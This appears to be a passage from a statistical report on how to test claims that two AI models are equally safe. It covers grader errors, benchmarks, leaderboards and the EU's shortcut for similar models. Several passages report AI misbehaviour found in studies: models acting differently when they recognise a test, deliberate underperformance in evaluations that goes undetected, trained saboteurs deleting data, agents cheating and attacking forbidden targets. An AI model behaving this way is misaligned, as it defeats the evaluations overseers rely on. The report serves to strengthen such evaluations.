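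The claim has to specify how to count failed runs, but the evaluator also has to find them. If the tool that makes the shortcut possible is broken, the agent can't take the shortcut and the run looks clean. Even careful organisations make such mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original runs. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, mentions that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic checked by hand that the unscanned environments looked no worse than the others, which removed much of METR's concern.

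### Graders that make mistakes

Evaluators usually rely on an automatic grader, often another language model, to decide which runs contain a violation. A grader's sensitivity is the share of violations it catches, and its specificity is the share of clean runs it leaves unflagged. The measured rate is

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the grader in the running example catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. The measured rates are

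A: 0.80 × 4.0% + 0.05 × 96.0% = 8.0%

B: 0.80 × 4.6% + 0.05 × 95.4% = 8.45%

The difference has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.45 pp, and the ratio from 1.15 to about 1.06. As in the earlier example of false flags, errors that affect both agents equally make them look more alike. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in drug trials that classify patients as responders or non-responders. If misclassification is equally common in both groups, and independent of other errors, it biases the result towards no effect.

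The measured difference is always the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. A 2 pp margin on the measured difference therefore allows a true difference of up to about 2.7 pp.

### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can reverse the calculation. The standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model graders, is

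true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For B, this gives (8.45% − 5%) / 0.75 = 4.6%. When the same error rates apply to both agents, the evaluator can divide the measured difference by 0.75 to recover the original 0.6 pp.

False flags increase the standard error, and the correction also divides it by 0.75, which increases it further. The table shows the paired analysis of the running example, assuming that the grader's mistakes are independent across runs.

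| Grader | Measured difference | 95% interval before correction | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.6 pp | −0.6 to +1.8 pp | −0.6 to +1.8 pp |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.45 pp | −1.7 to +2.6 pp | −2.3 to +3.5 pp |
| Catches 20%, no false flags | 0.12 pp | −0.6 to +0.9 pp | −3.2 to +4.4 pp |

With the middle grader, B no longer passes at 2 pp, with or without the correction. Matching the precision of an error-free grader would take about six times as many tasks. False flags at least widen the uncorrected interval, which gives the evaluator some warning.

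There is no such warning when a grader misses violations. With the last grader in the table, B would pass at a margin of 1 pp, although it failed at that margin with perfect grading. If B's true rate were 6.5%, which is outside a 2 pp margin, even an unpaired test on 1,000 tasks per agent with that grader would pass B about nine times in ten.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automatic judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in deployed agents that carry out transactions. It argues that if such a judge flags nothing, the operator can't use that result to put any limit on the true failure rate and needs independent human data.

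In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have labelled. If the grader catches 32 of 40 violations in the sample, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is roughly 65% to 90%. At a violation rate of 4%, people would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen runs to find 40 violations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes this extra uncertainty and proposes a way to choose which kinds of cases to label to shorten the interval. Labelling can't make up for a very poor grader, though. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small.

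*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reduces its dependence on a language-model grader by having a program count the violations it can verify mechanically. The grader judges only the remaining runs. *ScopeBench* reports the mechanical count as a lower bound alongside the uncorrected total, and uses the corrected figure only as a check. This approach also makes sense for a parity evaluation, provided that the mechanical checks are equally likely to catch violations by either agent.

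### When the grader errs more on one model

The correction for a shared error rate fails if the grader's error rate differs between the agents. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of A's clean runs but only 4% of B's, perhaps because B explains its actions more persuasively. B's measured rate falls to 7.5%, against 8.0% for A, so B looks safer than A even though it is less safe.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how overall accuracy can hide this problem. The study asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions, and an automatic scorer recorded whether each response made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six conditions. Each condition had only 48 responses, so chance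 could explain much of that spread.

A larger check on 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. Pressing a model to be certain raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 pp over a neutral prompt when measured by the automatic scorer, but by only 2.3 pp when measured by the reference rater, with an interval that included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the difference by 7.0 pp, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. Crayton compares prompts, not models, and the reference rater was itself a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing models A and B.

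Correcting each condition separately was too imprecise to help. For another pair of prompts, it changed the difference from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. The reference rater's labels for the matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. Crayton therefore recommends auditing both conditions on the same cases. For agents A and B, blinded human reviewers could regrade both agents' runs on the same random sample of tasks.

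The sample used to audit the scorer should not consist only of difficult cases. For the neutral prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in an audit that concentrated on hard responses, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. Hard cases help find a scorer's weaknesses, but they don't give the error rates needed to correct its results.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use. Suppose A takes the shortcut on 4% of real tasks and B on 8%. If B recognises half of the test tasks and behaves perfectly on those, while A recognises none, both take it on 4% of test tasks, and the test would miss the difference even with perfect grading and unlimited tasks.

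Recent models recognise tests often enough for this to matter, and some do so more often than their predecessors. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion misses cases in which a model suspected a test without writing that down. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations is "not always verbalized".

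Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, was more cautious. It ran Astra in six test environments, and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

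METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about the "sensitivity of the alignment assessment". METR thought the model's awareness that it was being tested might have weakened the results, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage was very low, and was more confident of this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

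Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. A modest effect can still be large compared with a parity margin. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, some prompts that hinted at a test or at grading shifted measured safety behaviour by 5 to 6 percentage points, more than twice the margin in the running example. The size of the shift depended on the wording and on which judge graded the answers.

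Test recognition can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK AISI hacking challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the test overstates the danger. Unlike most flaws in an evaluation, then, test recognition doesn't consistently favour a finding of parity. It can also produce a false finding of superiority if the candidate is better than the reference at spotting tests. The European Medicines Agency's fallback for trials with doubtful sensitivity is to try to prove that the candidate is better, but that doesn't protect against this error.

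*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends giving models matched pairs of prompts, one resembling a test and the other resembling real use. To support a parity claim, the evaluator could calculate the difference between A and B separately for each version. A result that holds only for the test-like prompts would poorly support the claim. Evaluators can also directly measure whether models recognize a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company and whether they can tell such a simulation from real deployment.

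### Adding a model that is less safe

The closest equivalent of a placebo group is a third model that the evaluator already knows is less safe than A, such as a version of A without safety training. The evaluator runs A, B and this third model on the same tasks with the same grader, and decides in advance how clearly the results must separate the third model from A. A reasonable minimum is that the whole 95% interval for the difference between those two lies above the parity margin. If it doesn't, the evaluator reports that the evaluation could not have supported a parity claim, whatever B's result.

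In the earlier example, removing A's safeguards raised its violation rate by 8 pp, with an interval of 5.6 to 10.4, which is well above a margin of 2 pp. With the grader that catches only a fifth of violations, the measured difference would be 1.6 pp, with an interval of about 0.5 to 2.7. An ordinary difference test would count that as a success because the interval excludes zero, but the stricter rule would not, because the interval extends below 2 pp.

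The difference would be about 6 pp with the grader that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%, and the interval would be 3.3 to 8.7, so this evaluation would pass. The evaluator should therefore also compare the result with the difference that careful human grading found. A drop from 8 to 6 pp would mean that the grader is shrinking differences by a quarter.

Sometimes the reference model's results show that an evaluation can detect unsafe behavior. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in very difficult hacking problems. Astra never attacked them, which could have meant that the trap didn't work, but GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them 55.4% of the time. A claim that two models are equally safe rarely comes with such evidence, because both models get similar scores.

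Researchers have deliberately built less safe models to check their evaluations. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to show ten quirks and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its unaltered version. Their evaluation tool distinguished the two for every quirk except self-promotion. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often. A failed control may therefore mean that the supposedly worse model is no worse, and the evaluator has to check this independently.

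In a harder test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts in total, and a human researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

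The average scores clearly separated only the most blatant saboteur from the benign models. The other two had produced incriminating transcripts, which the auditor had usually flagged individually, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured this evidence. A parity test on those averages could have missed two models trained to do harm. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so a parity evaluation should do this as well as compare rates.

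### How bad the control should be

A control that is much worse than A is easy to detect. Without pairing, a difference test needs about 180 tasks per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 12% from one of 4%. Distinguishing 6.5% from 4%, a gap just outside the margin, takes about 1,250 per model. An evaluation could therefore detect that the unprotected model is worse and still be too weak to support the claim about B. A better check would add a second control only slightly worse than the margin allows, such as an older release whose violation rate human graders have measured carefully.

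The kind of harm in the controls matters as much as the amount. A model without safety training may switch off a security check openly, while B might do it inside a long, plausible code change. A grader that catches the first may miss the second. The evaluator needs controls that contain the kinds of violation the claim covers, including some that are hard to notice.

An unprotected model also has no particular reason to behave well when it suspects a test, so an evaluation that distinguishes it from A could still miss a model that hides unsafe behavior during tests. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they did not train their saboteurs to hide. They suggest building models that underperform subtly, conceal their aims or behave well only during audits. Such controls are already needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, can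 deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection.

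## Comparing on several benchmarks and reading leaderboards

So far, agents A and B have faced one set of tasks with one kind of harm. Developers usually want to make a claim that covers several harms, such as sabotage, data leaks and bias, each with its own benchmark. They can average the results into one comparison or require parity on every benchmark. The same data can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

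### A pooled result and its parts

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored responses. The ReAct scaffold gives the model a few simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers.

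The study used four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a third set of questions measures sycophancy. The fourth, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, measures whether models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Each score is the share of responses that were safe, so here a negative change means less safety.

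Gringras fixed an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting the data. Gringras justified the margin by the effect on deployment decisions and by the spread between the models, which is wider than 2 points on every benchmark. But a wide spread doesn't make a 2-point loss harmless.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct use. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and both passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

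The results for each benchmark look very different. The table gives the change from direct use in percentage points, with 90% intervals. An asterisk marks equivalence within 2 percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3)* | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7)* | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
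| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3)* | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3)* | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons show equivalence. Some of the others fail because the scaffold made the models safer, which a one-sided test would allow. Eight of the 12 pass that test, but every scaffold still fails it on at least one benchmark.

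The multi-agent scaffold passed on average because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of a large loss on BBQ. That average depends on how many questions each benchmark contains. If BBQ had twice as many questions and nothing else changed, the pooled effect would be about −2.4 pp, outside the margin.

### Averages within a benchmark

An average across models can also hide differences within a single benchmark. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.2 pp, and its interval exceeded the margin by less than 0.1 pp. But Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 pp, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 pp. A slightly larger study might well have declared map-reduce equivalent to direct use on this benchmark, which would have been correct for the average but useless to anyone running either model. ReAct passed the equivalence test on the same questions, even though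 it raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 6.8 pp.

Changes in accuracy on different kinds of question can also cancel out in the overall score. In half of the BBQ questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage does answer. The scaffold's critic may have made the models too cautious, which is a different problem from making them more biased.

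The map-reduce result on XSTest/OR-Bench is more worrying. The average score improved, partly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. A developer who reported only the benchmark score would present this as a safety improvement.

The study was too small to test each model on each benchmark with a margin of 2 percentage points. Scaffolding changed the outcome in 14.8% of the paired comparisons that Gringras examined. At that discordance rate, a non-inferiority test needs about 2,900 questions for 80% power, but the benchmarks had between 500 and 817.

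### Question format and composite scores

Gringras also gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The format changed the scores on the safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 pp:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the grading. Either way, the format can change which model looks safest. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 had the highest multiple-choice score (57.1%), but Opus 4.6 had the highest open-ended score (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

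Format may also explain part of the map-reduce loss, because splitting a question usually removed the answer options from the sub-questions. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The benchmark score did fall by 7.3 pp, but this doesn't show that the models' underlying safety fell by that much.

Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient to find out whether one composite score could reliably separate the models. The coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, estimates the share of variation in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models rather than from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

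That interval is too wide to tell whether the composite is nearly useless or very good. The calculation used only five models, because the sycophancy data for Gemini 3 Pro were unusable. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy questions. Gringras concludes that such a score can't support a decision about whether to deploy a model. That conclusion is reasonable, but the data don't prove that composites are always unreliable.

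Gringras acknowledges several other limits. The ReAct scaffold had no external search, so it was closer to step-by-step reasoning than to a commercial agent. The models were versions from February 2026, and none of the benchmarks measured deception or help with weapons. Opus 4.6 also built most of the evaluation software, which might have biased the results in its favour. When Opus is excluded from the analysis, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 pp, and the effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

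Gringras also departed from the study's registered plan by changing the main statistical model, adding a sixth AI model and replacing the original sycophancy questions, which turned out to test factual recall. These changes affect the exact estimates, but large losses and gains would cancel in an average under any statistical model.

### Requiring every benchmark to pass

A model can pass a non-inferiority test on its average score and still fail on individual benchmarks, so a claim of parity on every benchmark requires a test on each one. The evaluator sets a margin for each benchmark, runs the non-inferiority tests separately and claims parity only if all of them pass. This is an intersection-union test, based on the same principle as TOST. Its null hypothesis is that B is worse by the margin or more on at least one benchmark.

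The evaluator therefore doesn't need a stricter threshold when running many tests. If B is unacceptably worse than A on data leaks, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and requiring it to pass nine others as well can't make a false claim more likely.

Drug regulators use the same rule. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a migraine drug that must relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The trial needs no correction for testing two outcomes, because success on only one isn't enough.

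Requiring B to pass every test reduces power. If A and B are equally safe and B has an 80% chance of passing each test, it passes two independent tests 64% of the time and all ten of ten only 11% of the time. The table shows what it takes to restore 80% power overall, using the running example's discordance of 3.6% and a margin of 2 percentage points on every benchmark.

| Benchmarks | Chance that all pass at 80% power each | Power needed on each for 80% overall | Tasks needed on each |
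|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 707 |
| 2 | 64% | 89% | 930 |
| 4 | 41% | 95% | 1,140 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 1,420 |

With ten benchmarks, the evaluator needs about twice as many tasks on each one, or roughly 14,200 in total, assuming B is exactly as safe as A on every benchmark. If B is slightly worse on one benchmark but still within the margin, that benchmark may need far more tasks than the rest.

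Relaxing each test to make up for the lost power would be a mistake. Suppose two independent tests each have a 16% error rate. A candidate at the margin on both would pass only about 2.5% of the time, but one at the margin on data leaks and clearly safe on sabotage would pass about 16% of the time. The FDA rejects even a small increase in each test's error rate, from 5% to 6% or 7%, because it would weaken the evidence on each outcome.

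### Benchmarks that measure similar things

Safety benchmarks often overlap in what they measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the variation between models.

This overlap doesn't make ten tests easier to pass together if the benchmarks have separate tasks, because their chance errors are separate even when they measure the same tendency. For a given pair of agents, the 11% figure therefore still holds. It would rise if the evaluator graded the same runs for several harms, because a lucky sample could then help on more than one test. This often happens in drug trials, where the same patients provide both outcomes.

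When benchmarks overlap, it is better to plan fewer tests. An evaluator could combine those that measure nearly the same thing and require parity on three groups instead of eight benchmarks. At 80% power each, B would then pass all the tests 51% of the time instead of 17%. Groups based on how most models score may hide an unusual weakness in B, so the evaluator should still report the result on every benchmark.

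Pooling is also reasonable for harms of similar severity, particularly when each is too rare to test alone. The FDA accepts combined outcomes such as heart attack, stroke or death partly for this reason. But it warns that a treatment can improve the combined result while making the most important outcome worse. A developer who pools minor policy violations with sabotage could likewise miss an increase in sabotage, so severe harms need their own tests and margins.

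### Claims that do need a correction

The rule changes if passing any one benchmark is enough for a claim. Suppose a developer tests B on ten benchmarks and advertises parity on whichever ones B passes. If B is exactly at the margin on all ten, it has about a 22% chance of passing at least one by luck.

*Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014) distinguishes this case, the union-intersection method, from the intersection-union method. Here, each test needs a lower error rate to keep the overall rate at its stated level. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten benchmarks, each test would use 0.25% instead of 2.5%, which takes about 70% more tasks for the same power.

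The four asterisks in the scaffold results come from 12 tests, each allowing a 5% error rate on either side. By a normal approximation based on the published intervals, three of the four results would still pass after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, but ReAct on sycophancy would not.

Choosing the benchmarks after seeing the results has the same effect. If a developer runs 20 tests and publishes only the ten that B passed, B appears to have passed every test. The evaluator has to list the benchmarks in advance and report the results for all of them.

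### Tied models on leaderboards

Leaderboards compare many models at once, and some give models the same rank if their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a third agent, C, takes the harmful shortcut on 60 of 1,000 tasks. Treating the three sets of runs as independent gives:

| Agent | Violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| B | 4.6% | 3.3% to 5.9% |
| C | 6.0% | 4.5% to 7.5% |

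All three intervals overlap, so A, B and C would share a rank. But a difference test between A and C gives a statistically significant result (p = 0.04). Overlap is a poor test because it effectively adds the two scores' margins of error. The margins for A and C are 1.2 and 1.5 pp, which add up to 2.7 pp, but the margin for their difference is only 1.9 pp.

A leaderboard could use proper difference tests instead and still mislead. B is not significantly different from A (p = 0.51) or from C (p = 0.16), yet A and C differ significantly. Any grouping that treats "not significantly different" as transitive will therefore misplace some models.

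Two models that are each equivalent to a third may not be equivalent to each other within the same margin. If A and B differ by less than 2 pp, and so do B and C, then A and C could still differ by almost 4 pp. The possible gap grows with each model added to the chain, so small differences between successive releases can add up. To call a group equivalent within 2 pp, the evaluator has to test every pair, which means ten tests for five models. No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary because all the tests must pass.

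In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and compared each model's average harm on its worst 5% of prompts. They placed models with overlapping intervals in the same tier and suggested that users may treat these models as interchangeable unless their application gives a reason not to. But the worst 5% contains only about 45 prompts, so the estimates are imprecise and the intervals overlap easily. With fewer prompts, even more models would appear interchangeable.

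The focus on the worst cases is still sensible, since an average can hide a few severe failures. But the data give it limited support, because ranking the 11 models by average harm or by their worst 5% gives the same order, except that two neighbouring models swap places.

### What an AILuminate grade means

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons, and uses 12,000 private prompts per language for the official test. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain, the grade depends on how the system's violation rate compares with that of a reference system. MLCommons was still using this scale in June 2026:

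| Grade | Violations compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses, whatever the reference's rate |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

The "Good" rating is meant to describe a system similar to the reference, so it implies a ratio margin of 1.5. If the reference violates on 2% of prompts, another system can violate on almost 3% and still be rated Good. Ghosh and colleagues don't justify this limit in terms of harm.

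The grade doesn't test the margin either, because it uses the observed ratio without a confidence interval. A system whose true ratio is exactly 1.5 would be graded Good about half the time, while a non-inferiority test would pass it 2.5% of the time.

Suppose the reference violates on 240 of 12,000 prompts and another system violates on 348. The observed ratio is 1.45, so the system is rated Good. If the results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.23 to 1.71. The data show that the system is less safe than the reference, and they don't rule out a ratio above 1.5. To pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.5, the system would need an observed ratio of about 1.27 or lower.

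The grades for individual hazards are much less certain. If the prompts are split evenly, each hazard has 1,000. With 20 violations for the reference and 29 for the system, the ratio is again 1.45, but the interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.5.

The overall grade can also hide a serious failure on one hazard. Suppose the system matches the reference's 2% rate on 11 hazards but gives violating responses to 8% of the weapons prompts. Its overall rate is 2.5%, or 1.25 times the reference's, so it is graded Good overall but Poor on weapons. MLCommons publishes the grades for each hazard, and a buyer should read them before relying on the overall one.

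### Grading errors and a moving reference

Ghosh and colleagues say that the largest source of error is probably the automatic grader, which wrongly flags many safe responses, and that a system's error band can span several grades. They argue that the grader's bias has a much smaller effect on grades because the reference's score is biased in the same way.

That argument is only partly right because, as with agents A and B, false flags push ratios towards 1. Suppose the reference's true violation rate is 1% and another system's is 2%, which should be graded Fair. If the grader catches every violation but also flags 3% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 4.0% and 4.9%. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.24, and the system's grade rises to Good.

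False flags may also make the top grade unattainable. If the grader flags 0.2% of safe responses, a perfectly safe system would score 0.2% and miss the 0.1% limit for Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system had received that grade on either the main benchmark or the jailbreak version.

The reference also changes over time. It takes the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. As small models improve, the standard becomes stricter, so it doesn't become outdated. But a system's grade can fall without any change in the system, so grades from different years aren't directly comparable. The rule also guarantees that at least two small open models are always graded Good or better, even if all small open models are unsafe.

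MLCommons sometimes describes its grades more strongly than the scale supports. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that grades above and below Good indicate "significantly" higher and lower safety, but describes no significance test. Another edition of the page says that good grades indicate a risk as low as the reference's or lower, although a Good system may have nearly 50% more violations than the reference. A more accurate description would be "observed violations below 1.5 times the reference's".

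### One index or separate results

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that merges five evaluations into one score for how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Such an index is useful for finding models worth a closer look, but equal scores don't show that two models are equally safe. In a simple average, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones ties with one that refuses 90% and answers 98%, even though the second complies with five times as many harmful requests.

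Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 17 benchmarks separately, which better suits a test that requires a pass on every benchmark. For Gemini 4 Neon, it reports a 5.7% chance that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and cheating in 8.0% of agent runs. A developer could set a different margin for each harm.

Even these separate figures are averages. The cheating rate is the mean across 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the rest would also score 8.0%. Someone whose work resembles one of those two scenarios would face a risk of cheating much higher than 8.0%.

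## Checking parity claims in EU rules and developers' reports

Parity claims can also have legal consequences. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, the developer of an advanced AI model may skip some outside testing if the model is similar enough to an older one that qualifies as safe. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the part on safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

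### The EU's shortcut for similar models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models. Their developers must assess several large-scale risks before release, including help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". A model can be a reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

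- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, which the chapter assumes for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows an older model, such as one released in June 2025, to serve as a reference without ever having gone through the full assessment. For such a model, only the third condition concerns how dangerous it is.

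A new model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it also meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The model's scores on light-weight capability benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

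This status removes or reduces four duties:

| Usual duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model (Appendix 3.5) | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the status holds for every identified risk |
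| Publish a summary of the safety report where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |

The developer still has to assess the model itself and explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The shortcut has a sensible purpose, because developers release many small updates and repeating every outside test for each one would take up scarce evaluators' time. METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe models in a template that developers can adapt for their own safety frameworks. But because "similarly safe" status also removes the duty to publish a summary, the public may never learn that a developer has used it, or on what evidence.

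The chapter also does not state directly whether a model that skipped outside testing can become the reference for the next one, which would allow the gradual drift described earlier. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the chapter elsewhere refers to "exempted" parts of that assessment as work still to complete. This suggests that a model that skipped the testing would not qualify.

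### Equal capabilities with different safeguards

The benchmark condition concerns what a model can do, unlike the comparison of agents A and B, which concerned their behavior. Lower capability scores are some evidence of safety, since a model that can't plan a cyberattack can't help with one. But two models with the same score on virology questions may differ greatly in how often they answer dangerous ones.

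Only the third condition covers that difference, and it depends on whether the developer knows of one. A developer who does little testing will know of few differences, so this condition can favour developers who test less, just as a difference test with a small sample can. The chapter limits the problem by requiring developers to evaluate their safeguards and by counting other reasonable grounds for concern. It does not require them to measure the difference in harmful behaviour between the two models and keep it within a stated limit.

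Outside testers found such a difference in a recent case. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological capabilities compared with earlier models, with no distinct step up. But with the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

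Versions with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so the weakness would not necessarily have reached users. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to use the EU shortcut for this model, and its own staff might have found the problem later. Still, a comparison of capability scores could easily have missed it. Outside testers found the difference in safeguards, and the shortcut allows a developer to skip outside testing.

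### Margin of error and tolerable difference

The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" mixes up the margin of error with a tolerable difference. The margin of error reflects chance and shrinks as the developer adds questions, while the tolerable difference depends only on how much extra capability would matter.

Suppose the reference model would solve 50% of a large set of hacking tasks and the new model would solve 60%. The table shows how often the new model would pass under three readings of the rule if the developer tested each model on a separate random sample of those tasks.

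| Tasks per model | Score not significantly higher | Score at most 1 pp higher | 95% interval for the difference ends below 5 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 18% | under 1% |
| 200 | 48% | 3% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

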